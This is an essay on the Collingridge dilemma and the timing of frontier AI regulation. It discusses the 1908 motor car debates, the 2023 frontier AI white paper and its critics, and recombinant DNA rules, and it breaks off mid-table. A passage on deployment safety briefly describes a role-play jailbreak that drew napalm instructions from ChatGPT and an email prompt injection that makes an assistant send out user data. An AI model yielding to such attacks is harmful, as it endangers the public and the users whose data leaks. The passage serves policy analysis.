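# The Collingridge Dilemma and the Timing of Frontier AI Regulation

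## What Collingridge argued in 1980, and the remedy he proposed

The Collingridge dilemma is that a society can steer a new technology most easily while it knows little about the harm the technology will do, and by the time the harm is plain, steering has become expensive. It is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar at the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The dilemma is now a standard reference in technology assessment, and it bears directly on the dispute over frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their day). Some people want binding rules on those models before serious harm occurs, while others want governments to wait for better evidence, and both sides can find some support in Collingridge's argument.

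As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Collingridge argued that people can avoid a harmful effect only if they know that a technology has or will have it and can change the technology. He claimed on page 19 of his book that these two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling the technology's development, but by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

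Early in a technology's development there is a knowledge problem, because too little is known to say which rule is needed. Later there is a control problem, because the need is clear but change is expensive and people resist it. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson explains that knowledge means knowing what the risks are, which activities drive them and through what mechanism. Without the mechanism, nobody can say which intervention would help or what else it would do. Control takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and enough political support to use them. Parson also explains why knowledge and control are so often not available at the same time. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and enjoyed by particular people, while the harms tend to arrive late and affect everyone a little, so a technology usually has committed defenders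 before it has organised critics.

### The motor car in 1908 and since

Collingridge used the motor car as his example. He argued that in 1908 people could still have changed the car's design and use fairly easily, but could not have predicted air pollution, the problems with lead in petrol or the drain on a non-renewable fuel. Today those effects are well known but very hard to change.

The House of Lords debated motor cars on 29 July 1908, and Hansard (1908), the parliamentary record, shows that well-informed people were worried mostly about dust. Material prepared for a Royal Commission and printed in Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) had already identified dust as the main cause of feeling against the car. The Commission, which reported in July 1906, found that cars raised little dust below ten miles an hour and much more between twelve and twenty. A market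 gardener at Brentford told the Commission that dust destroyed the value of his produce.

The Lords had less evidence on accidents. Lord Willoughby, who opened the debate, cited a count compiled from newspaper reports for 1907, which gave 932 accidents and 215 people killed. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, replied with an estimate he had made during Willoughby's speech. About 60,000 cars and 40,000 motor cycles, each travelling 100 miles a week, would cover more than 500 million miles a year, and he thought the number of accidents small for that distance. The Lords had no better evidence than these figures, and both concerned harms that people could already see.

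The debate fits less well with the idea that change was easy in 1908. Willoughby complained that motorists had "every possible social and financial influence behind them", and that the police could not enforce the twenty-mile-an-hour limit on open roads. Montagu warned that drastic legislation would hit many workers and a large amount of capital. So the control problem had already begun when some 60,000 cars were on the road.

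Tring Local History Museum's *A Brief History of English Roads* puts the number of cars in Britain at about 8,000 at the start of the twentieth century and 21 million at its end. *Locked into the car* (2018), a study from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), traces how interchangeable parts, mass production, low prices and clever marketing made the petrol car succeed, and how social habits then formed around it, along with rural living, congestion and land given over to roads. Collingridge called this entrenchment, the build-up of investment, habits, linked technologies and interests that makes a technology hard to change. Changing an entrenched technology means changing many others that depend on it. Rules can also become entrenched.

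Even the cure for the dust may well have deepened people's dependence on the car. Montagu reported that villages in Hampshire had laid dustless paving "with excellent results". This was a sensible response to a known harm, but it also removed a grievance against the car and made the roads better suited to more and faster cars.

### How strict the dilemma is

Collingridge never put the dilemma in strict logical form. Croy does it for him:

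- Either a technology is at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or it is at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow.
- If it is at the early stage, control is not possible.
- If it is at the late stage, control is not feasible.
- So control is either not possible or not feasible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it has to reject a premise. Croy rejects the first. He points out that the electric car was a new technology in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Prediction is reliable by degrees, and many technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment for inclusive and responsible research*, similarly warn against reading Collingridge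 as offering a choice between early and late intervention.

Parson disputes the premise about late control. If it were always true, nobody could ever have managed a technological risk, yet industrial countries have managed many. They cleaned up cars, for example, even though they started only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Parson then sorts risks by how favourable the conditions for knowledge and control are, and finds the tension much milder for some kinds than for others.

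These objections count against the syllogism more than against Collingridge, whose own wording is looser. He wrote that control is difficult, and "not rarely impossible". The dilemma still holds as a strong tendency, but it isn't enough to determine whether the time has come for a rule on any particular technology.

### Deciding under ignorance

Collingridge did not conclude that governments should ban new technologies early, nor that they should give up. He thought most people had attacked the problem from the wrong end, by trying to predict better. Standard decision theory, for instance, asks the decider to list the possible states of the world, give each a probability, and choose the option with the highest expected value:

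EV(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is how well option a turns out in that state. Collingridge argued that with a young technology, the decision-maker can't list all the states, let alone assign them probabilities. This is a decision under ignorance rather than under risk. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by finding errors, Collingridge assumed that mistakes would happen and asked which choices leave people best able to correct them.

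Collingridge called such choices corrigible. (He applied the word to decisions, policies and technologies, while AI researchers use it for an AI system that lets people correct it.) A decision is highly corrigible if people can find out soon and at little expense that it was wrong, the error does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. Someone therefore has to keep looking for mistakes after the decision, which he called monitoring.

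Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list seven means Collingridge offered for keeping a technology under control. The most familiar is to keep options open. An electricity supply made up of many small stations of different kinds can do without any one of them, unlike a supply that depends on a few very large stations, whose power may be cheaper while all goes well. Croy objects that every decision closes some options and opens others, so maximising their number makes no sense. He argues that what matters is how many good options remain, and early on nobody can tell which those are. He is right that the number of options is the wrong measure, but his objection has less force when the question is whether any alternative exists.

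A choice can also be insensitive to error, meaning that people find and fix a mistake quickly and the wrong choice turns out almost as well as the right one would have. The Hampshire paving was a modest example, because if the surface had failed, the loss would have been some stretches of village road.

Controllability depends partly on what Collingridge called the "control cost" of a decision, which is the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is sunk in them. In Croy's example from education, a teacher advised by a program can notice a bad recommendation and disregard it, but if the program makes the decision itself, nobody is in place to do that and somebody has to rewrite the software. Croy mentions one system that ended up replacing the graduate assistants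 who marked students' work.

Entrenchment is easier to limit in advance than to reverse. Dependence on the car, for example, would have been easier to limit before housing and shops spread out to suit drivers. Genus and Stirling take Collingridge's approach to imply that a state should not give heavy subsidies and tax allowances to a favoured technology. Collingridge also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become established. Competition works against this approach because firms or countries that race to perfect the same design stop exploring others.

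Collingridge's "hedging circle" describes how forecasts can come true because people act on them. Energy planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast looks sound and the planners repeat the exercise. The circle continues because planners treat a shortage as the mistake to avoid and hardly consider the cost of building too much. To break it, they would have to weigh both errors and compare large stations fairly with smaller local supply and with using less energy.

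Experts can also prolong a mistake. Collingridge's example is Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a limit for safe exposure that was wrong. Kehoe dominated the field, so few people could contradict him. Unequal funding and official secrecy have the same effect. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with their acting as advocates, provided others could examine and attack what they said. Parson describes a related mechanism, taken from the work of Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, that doesn't require a dominant expert. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch a fishery can sustain, and political pressure resolves the doubt in favour of a larger one. Cases like these suggest that the knowledge problem and the control problem are not really separate, because people with a stake in a technology also influence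 what everyone else believes about it.

Finally, Collingridge was wary of very large units. He treated long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes in developing countries, the US space shuttle and, his leading example, nuclear power. Large units bring savings if the decision to build them was right, but a wrong decision takes years to discover, and by then most of the money has been spent.

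### What correction costs

Collingridge acknowledged that flexibility and easy control are usually expensive, and Croy bases his main objection on that admission. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have worked out what monitoring the air would cost or how much it would be worth. The advice to choose the more corrigible path is then hard to apply at the stage it was meant for. Speed also matters more than flexibility for some goals, and Croy gives the search for a cure for AIDS as an example.

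Collingridge gave a reply of sorts in his next book, *Critical Decision Making* (1982), where he argued that one can judge how flexible a system is from the system alone, without predicting what will happen to it. That seems correct, since an engineer can tell that a plant takes ten years to build without knowing the future price of power. But this only ranks options by flexibility, and Croy asked how much flexibility is worth having. Answering that requires at least a rough idea of how bad the mistakes might be. Croy proposes, more modestly, that some of the alternatives people are developing should always be corrigible.

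This matters for regulation because people often disagree about how large the possible harm is. Someone who expects small, frequent mistakes will think heavy precautions wasteful, while someone who thinks a single mistake could be enormous will give up a good deal to be able to stop.

### A much cited dilemma and a neglected remedy

Most writers who use the dilemma leave out the remedy. Genus and Stirling reviewed how scholars of "responsible innovation", a movement to bring public values into research early, draw on Collingridge, and found that they invoke the dilemma often. Some of these scholars also discuss corrigibility, but they tend to reduce it to monitoring and fixing errors, and they pass over most of his other ideas, including the hedging circle, the dogmatism of experts and the costs of scale. Genus and Stirling critically read only one literature, so their review can't show how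 people use the dilemma in law or politics. Without the remedy, the dilemma looks like a choice between acting blindly and acting too late, which Collingridge wrote most of the book to escape.

Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but he did not explain how to identify them beforehand, how to involve them, or how they could prevail against better-placed interests. He paid little attention to institutions. His preference for small steps also fits poorly with problems such as climate change, which seem to demand large and fast ones. In his defense, Genus and Stirling argue that small steps can add up to a transformation, but they concede that the tension remains.

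The last complaint seems the most serious. Small steps are safe when policymakers can see the results of each one before they have to take the next. If the technology develops faster than the results come in, or if delay is itself the mistake, a policy of small steps may never catch up.

### Thierer and the pacing problem

Adam Thierer, a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, starts from the same difficulty but reaches a quite different conclusion. His *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front, begins with the pacing problem, the idea that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. He draws on Larry Downes, who wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Thierer thinks this happens because new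 technologies combine with one another and with ever cheaper computing, people quickly absorb new tools and expect better ones, and governments have become worse at adapting.

Thierer treats the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem that puts more weight on social habits and implies a solution, which is to control the technology while it is young. He connects that solution with the precautionary principle, which he defines as holding back an innovation until its developers can prove it will do no harm. His definition is stricter than the version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, which says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Thierer himself favors "permissionless innovation", in which people may by default try out new technologies without first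 asking a regulator. Society then deals with problems as they appear, often through "soft law" such as voluntary standards and codes of conduct. He writes that people will adapt and "muddle through", as they have many times before.

This reading of Collingridge is unfair, as the phrase "muddle through" shows. It goes back to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose essay "The Science of Muddling Through" (1959) defended making policy in small steps and was one of the main influences on Collingridge. Collingridge and Thierer both favour trial and error, and Thierer is right that calls for early control often come without a workable plan. But Collingridge wanted people to rule out, before a trial starts, decisions that they could not take in small steps, whereas Thierer trusts society to recover afterwards.

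The record of past muddling only partly supports Thierer. Parson, who is broadly positive about that record, adds that allowing harm first and controlling it later counts as success only if the harm causes no sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Urban air pollution more or less met that condition, but nobody knows at the start whether a new technology will.

### Four questions for any case

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions beneath the dilemma, about time, knowledge, and power and who holds it. We can examine particular cases by turning these assumptions into questions and applying Collingridge's concern that mistakes be correctable to the rule as well as the technology. The motor car in 1908 can serve as a first test.

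1. What did people know at the time? The answer has to come from what they wrote then, since almost any harm looks foreseeable afterwards. In 1908 they knew a lot about dust and something about accidents.
2. What could they still change? The Royal Commission named three ways to reduce the dust: alter the structure of the car, treat the roads, or regulate speed. Willoughby thought the road treatment impracticable, and he doubted that anyone had yet invented a car that could do twenty miles an hour without raising dust.
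3. Who could change it? Parliament could, and local authorities could limit speeds if the Local Government Board, a central department, approved. Drivers had a say as well, in practice. Willoughby told the Lords that society had set itself to thwart the police.
4. How easily could they correct the rule they chose?

On the last question, the law of 1908 was better than it looked. The Motor Car Act of 1903 was temporary, and Parliament kept it alive through a yearly bill that renewed expiring laws. That made it an early adaptive rule, one written so that people can revise it as evidence arrives, through review dates, expiry clauses, delegated powers or standards that an agency can update. Parliament had an opportunity to amend the Act every year. The minister who replied to Willoughby agreed that it needed amendment in many respects, but other business had left no time, and the government was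 renewing it unchanged. He hoped the eventual replacement would be permanent and would not "have to be tinkered with continually".

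## The 2023 proposal to regulate frontier models before they caused harm

For years, people who worried about advanced AI had no agreed list of rules for governments to adopt. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark were still making the case that governments should monitor AI development. By mid-2023 this gap had become much smaller, Markus Anderljung told Luisa Rodriguez of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Anderljung, head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, explained that if the most capable models need enormous amounts of computation, people know roughly which systems to watch, and only a handful of companies can build them.

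Public events also pushed governments towards concrete rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), an article for the website Lawfare, describes several of these events.

- In November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in under two months.
- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models bigger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest.
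- In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models.
- In July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including a promise to test models before release.
- In November 28 governments, the United States and China among them, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

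Neither the commitments nor the declaration had legal force. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper also published in July 2023, proposed a permanent regulatory regime with legally binding rules. Some of its 24 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and not all 24 endorsed every claim.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (general-purpose models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each person, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. The word "could" matters because the paper also said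 that no model then in use appeared to have such capabilities. The paper called for governments to prepare rules for the next generation of models before anyone had seen it.

### Why waiting for evidence might fail

Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three problems: unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation. Each is a problem of timing, because either the evidence arrives too late or the means of control disappear before anyone can act on the evidence.

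The unexpected capabilities problem is a version of Collingridge's knowledge problem. As developers use more computation and data, a model's average error on its training task (for a language model, predicting the next fragment of text) falls fairly smoothly. But nobody can reliably predict which skills will come with the lower error. Researchers had seen models improve quite suddenly at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. In the interview, Anderljung illustrated this with a model that guesses at the product of two three-digit numbers and scores badly for a long time, until it acquires a method that works.

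People discover some capabilities only after a model is released. Researchers had used GPT-3 widely for nine months before they discovered that it did much better when asked to think step by step. Customers can also train a model further on their own data or connect it to tools such as search engines, and either can give it abilities that the developer never tested. If people learn what a model can do mainly by releasing it, a government that waits for evidence will usually get that evidence after release.

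Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the sudden jumps were a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing scoring, which makes steady improvement look abrupt. This matters for timing because steady improvement could serve as a warning. The white paper replied that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a car crashes, and that nobody knows beforehand which gradual measure will predict them. The reply seems fair for 2023, but it implies that better measurement would shrink the problem. Users made discoveries after release whether or not the jumps were real.

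The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably control what a released model does. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep getting around the refusals. In April 2023 someone got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading the message sends out the user's data. The same output can be harmless or harmful depending on a context the developer never sees. Anderljung and Korinek inferred that developers can't simply add safety after training, and that some of the important decisions come before or during it, such as which data to leave out.

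The control problem is most severe when models proliferate. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost vastly less. Far more people could therefore misuse such a model than could build it. Anderljung and colleagues collected five examples of how quickly capabilities had spread.

| Original model | What happened next | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates faces | Nvidia published it openly, and fake social media accounts used its pictures later that year | Immediate |
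| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | Other researchers released OpenFold, a similar model | About 2 years |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Users posted its weights online against Meta's terms | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers built a rough imitation, Alpaca, for under $600 | About 3 months |

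The examples are uneven, as the paper partly acknowledges. It describes them as not necessarily typical and notes later research finding that Alpaca's method fails to match the larger model. DeepMind was also a company that governments could regulate. LLaMA matters most for regulation because nobody can recall a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, once copies are on many computers.

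Anderljung and colleagues came close to restating the Collingridge dilemma in a footnote, where they observed that people may not learn how important it was to contain a model until someone has already published, reproduced or stolen it. But unlike the car, which became entrenched slowly, a published model can escape control within days, before anyone depends on it. A company that offers a model only through its own service, however, can still restrict or withdraw it, at least until someone steals the weights.

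### What the regime would contain

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks, and they did not want governments to put all of them in place at once.

"Frontier AI Regulation" began with safety standards, which developers, academics, civil society and government would write together and revise often, and which could later become law. It also proposed visibility measures, which give a government information about models without limiting what anyone may build, including registration, reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. According to the paper, governments could immediately encourage standards and consider more visibility measures.

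The remaining block was compliance, with options ranging from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that could issue fines, to licensing. Licensing is a substantive restriction because a company without a licence may not proceed. It could apply only to wide release, as with medicines, or to development as well. The proposal gave several reasons for including development: thieves can take a model before release, companies use models internally, and small trials blur the line between testing and deployment. The United States already required special certification for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins.

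Under the 2023 proposal, licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. Many accounts of the debate leave out these conditions. According to the proposal, licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

The regime would enforce a minimum set of safety standards:

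- Developers assess a model during training and immediately afterwards. They ask what dangerous capabilities it has or could have, and how reliably it does what its users and developers intend. A capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could do without it.
- Outside experts test the model and check the assessment, with enough access, time and money to do it properly.
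- Developers decide on release according to the assessed risk. A model with no apparent severe risk needs no extra limits, while one whose severe risks they cannot reduce stays unreleased, and they should consider deleting it. Where the assessment is inconclusive, they might watch the model closely for 12 months before classing it as safe.
- After release, developers repeat a lighter assessment every three months or so, and keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly.

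Much of this resembles Collingridge's remedy. Repeated assessment is what he called monitoring, and quick withdrawal keeps the control cost low. Another standard suggested in the proposal was to avoid large jumps in the capability of frontier models. A rule might limit a new model to a certain multiple of the computation used for the largest model "known to be safe". Limiting the size of each step in this way would address the worry that technology moves faster than results come in, provided that regulators could tell which models were safe.

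The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" acknowledged that existing tests of frontier models relied heavily on judgement and that no comprehensive set of them existed. The proposed regime therefore needed evidence that its own standards were supposed to produce, which is a good reason to start with standards and reporting rather than licences.

### What the authors conceded about acting too early

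Anderljung and colleagues wrote that "premature government action could risk ossification", meaning that rules might harden around a poor understanding of the technology. They feared that badly aimed duties could slow safety research, and that a regulator without enough expertise might end up serving the companies it regulated. They also warned that governments could abuse a power to restrict AI, and that companies might move to countries with looser rules. Their plan depended on capable models continuing to need large resources. They thought that if millions of people could build such a model, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen society's defences.

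They described the timing of regulation as a balance between having institutions ready before the biggest risks arrive and waiting to learn what those risks are, citing Richard Worthington's 1982 review of Collingridge's book. Bova, Di Stefano and Han had cited the same review a few months earlier in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), which applied the Collingridge dilemma to AI regulation.

Bova and colleagues modelled companies racing to build a new AI capability, and their model shows what acting too early could mean. Suppose that skipping safety work makes a company s times as fast but brings a probability r of disaster that wipes out its gains. If the prize is large compared with the cost of safety work and no regulator intervenes, their payoffs imply that two careful companies do better in total than two careless ones when

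r > 1 − 1/s

The companies tend to end up careless, however, until r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two limits are about 33% and 78%. Between them, a regulator can help by making companies take care. Below 33%, forcing them to slow down loses more than it saves, which Bova and colleagues call over-regulation. The percentages depend on a very simplified race, and this comparison counts the companies' payoffs but not harm to anyone else. The model is still useful for showing where the difficulty lies, because people know least about r and s when a technology is young.

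Despite their doubts, Anderljung and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about the best approach should not prevent immediate action. In a short summary, also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager took a more tentative position, which is much weaker than a call to license AI and easier to defend. They listed as an open question whether licensing was "warranted and feasible right now", and they backed preliminary measures while admitting that nobody yet knew which ones would be most useful.

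### The objections of 2023

Critics attacked licensing before the white paper appeared. In June, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that a licence would restrain only those who chose to apply for one, and would at most buy "a few years". They estimated that Falcon, a capable open model, had cost under $1 million to train. It used 384 processors for 60 days, which comes to about $800,000 at the lowest hourly price they quote and $2.3 million at the highest. They also noted that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. In the meantime, they argued, licensing would favour incumbents. If thousands of applications ran on a few companies' models, one security flaw could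 affect all those applications, and the companies would strongly influence which opinions people encountered.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, commented on the white paper before it came out, and his reply began as an adversarial review of a kind common in computer security. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that if AI progress levels off, the rules would be unnecessary but tolerable. If AI instead becomes the most powerful technology in history, a licensing board and a few companies would control it, everyone else would use a restricted version, and the arrangement might be impossible to undo. This argument applies Collingridge's control problem to the regulation itself. Howard reasoned that a model can do no harm until somebody uses it, so he wanted governments to regulate use instead, with liability for those who cause harm and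 disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Anderljung and Korinek answered that frontier models would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so the duties would fall on a handful of rich companies. They granted that the market might become more concentrated, and proposed subsidies for smaller developers and active use of competition law. They agreed with Howard that regulating use deals with many harms, but argued that some risks need earlier action. The white paper's reason was that criminals and hostile states are much harder to regulate than hospitals or banks. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion of the authors who worked at AI companies "healthy" and invited readers to challenge the argument.

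The answer on cost is only partly convincing. Howard put the price of a leading model at about $100 million, which any company in the Fortune Global 2000 could afford. If he was right, a licence could exclude firms that the price alone would not. Still, it is strange to dismiss "a few years" when the complaint is that nobody knows enough yet, because those years would be worth having if people used them to find out how dangerous the models were. However, the licensing system might outlast its purpose, and Howard's warning about rules that nobody can undo applies much more to licences than to reports.

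Howard also thought the risks were speculative. "We have time", he wrote, citing a forecast by Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged uncertainty about how dangerous the next models would be, but argued that AI had repeatedly beaten forecasters' expectations on standard tests and that the chance of dangerous capabilities was high enough to justify preparation. It gave no number for that chance, so readers could not check whether it was high enough. The forecast Howard cited does not estimate that chance either, since a model could help someone attack a power grid long before it could do most human work.

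Others complained that talk of future catastrophe distracted people from present harm. Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the design behind today's language models, called it "an absurd use of our time" to spend all of it debating extinction. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that current harms were urgent, presented their plan as a complement to other rules, and noted that most of their standards would suit existing models too. Their response shows that regulation could in principle address both present and future harms, but it doesn't deal with legislators' limited attention, which had also delayed reform of the Motor Car Act.

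### A rule without a settled object

The 2023 proposal offered the least in reply to the objection that nobody had defined what the law should regulate. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief published in November 2023, warned that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule was not self-evident, required value judgments, and in some cases might not be technically possible. It recommended outside audits with government oversight and reporting of harmful incidents, so that officials could learn about the risks first.

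Anderljung and colleagues had already said that their definition was too imprecise for law. It is also circular, because a regulator has to judge whether a model might be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some of the authors preferred a definition that covers any development that advances general capabilities, which avoids the judgement about danger but could include harmless models.

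As an example of a simpler test, the paper suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training, which it estimated would cost around $100 million or more. Developers can calculate this figure before training begins, and those who reach the threshold can usually afford to comply. But training methods improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. If efficiency doubled annually, the threshold would have to fall to 5 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two to cover models of the same ability. The paper proposed that a formula could set these reductions. Someone could also publish a model just below the threshold, which others could then train beyond it, so the paper considered light duties for models that used a tenth or a hundredth as much computation.

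Anderljung and Korinek described computation as only a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. By the time they wrote, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had adopted 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold. A rough proxy is easier to justify for reporting than for licensing, because an unnecessary report creates some paperwork, while wrongly denying a license could stop a useful model.

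The dispute over what to regulate continued after 2023. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, found that the approval model used for medicines fits frontier AI poorly, partly because the regulated product is so hard to define. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate developers instead of models, triggered by a measure such as annual spending on AI research or computation. That measure would be more stable than a list of capabilities, though a company could reach the threshold without building anything dangerous. Any licence in the United States would also face legal difficulties. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies limits under the First Amendment and administrative law, and the need for a clear definition of when developers gain a legal interest in their models.

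### The four questions in mid-2023

People knew quite a lot about how harm might arise, having seen skills appear without warning, safeguards fail and LLaMA's weights spread. They had much less evidence that a general-purpose model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it proposed over 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, but the white paper's definition excludes narrow systems like this one. Even the critics of licensing wanted better evidence about present harms. Two weeks after attacking licensing, Narayanan and Kapoor called on companies to publish transparency reports because the debate was taking place "in a data vacuum".

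Much could still change in 2023. The next generation of models had not been released, few companies could afford to train one, and the most capable models were available only through their owners' services. Nobody could take back the open models already in circulation, but Howard himself judged the best of them weaker than GPT-4. On this point, 2023 looks more favourable to early action than 1908.

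The companies could make most of the changes themselves, and in July seven of them promised to make some. But Anderljung and Korinek noted that even if the Department of Commerce learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what the US government could do to stop it. Some emergency and consumer-protection powers might have applied, but Congress had not designed any of them for this purpose. Reporting alone would therefore have informed officials without giving them much control.

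How easily governments could correct the rules would depend on which parts of the proposal they adopted. They could revise a reporting form or a testing standard fairly easily, but a licence could be harder to change because companies that hold one may want to keep others out. Anderljung and Korinek said governments should relax or redirect the rules if AI proved less risky than expected, if progress slowed enough for policy to respond after harms appeared, or if small open models came to dominate. But someone would have to notice those changes and act on them. A promise of regular updates is weaker than a yearly expiry date like the Motor Car Act's, and even that did not guarantee a revision.

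## Recombinant DNA: early limits that were relaxed as evidence came in

In the 1970s American biologists accepted strict limits on the new field of recombinant DNA research before it had harmed anyone, and the government loosened those limits within a few years. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for early, adaptive rules. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They cut the DNA with enzymes, attach a piece of it to a carrier that a cell will copy (often a virus or a plasmid, a small DNA molecule found in bacteria), and put the result into a host cell. The host copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether a foreign gene might make it dangerous.

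### From one postponed experiment to Asilomar

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, began by postponing his own work. He had been joining other DNA to that of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli* cultures and endanger laboratory workers. Berg had no plan to put tumour genes into bacteria, but he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

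At a conference in June 1973, researchers reported that they could now join DNA from very different sources. Most attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the conference, wrote to the academy that such work might eventually create new viruses with unpredictable behaviour, and asked for a committee to study the problem. The academy turned to Berg. By then other laboratories were requesting the new plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them planned the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up.

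In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile science. They wanted it to last only until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, all of them observed the moratorium.

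About 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work should resume behind suitable barriers, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to attempt with the facilities then available. The meeting's summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk, with greater protection at the beginning and revisions as scientists learned more. It said the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive".

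The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's agency for medical research, took sixteen months to turn this into detailed guidelines. Its advisory committee debated three versions, and most people who wrote to criticise an early draft thought it was too lax. The version NIH issued on 23 June 1976 was stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. For example, Asilomar would have allowed a scientist to put the part of SV40's DNA that does not cause cancer into an *E. coli* plasmid with minimal containment, but NIH required one of its two highest containment levels.

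### How the guidelines worked

The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft statement of their environmental effects, describes four levels of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments, and a safety cabinet for work that could release many droplets into the air |
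| P3 | Separation from public areas, air flowing inwards, and cabinets for all work with open vessels |
| P4 | A sealed and isolated facility with air locks, showers, gas-tight cabinets, and treatment of all air and waste |

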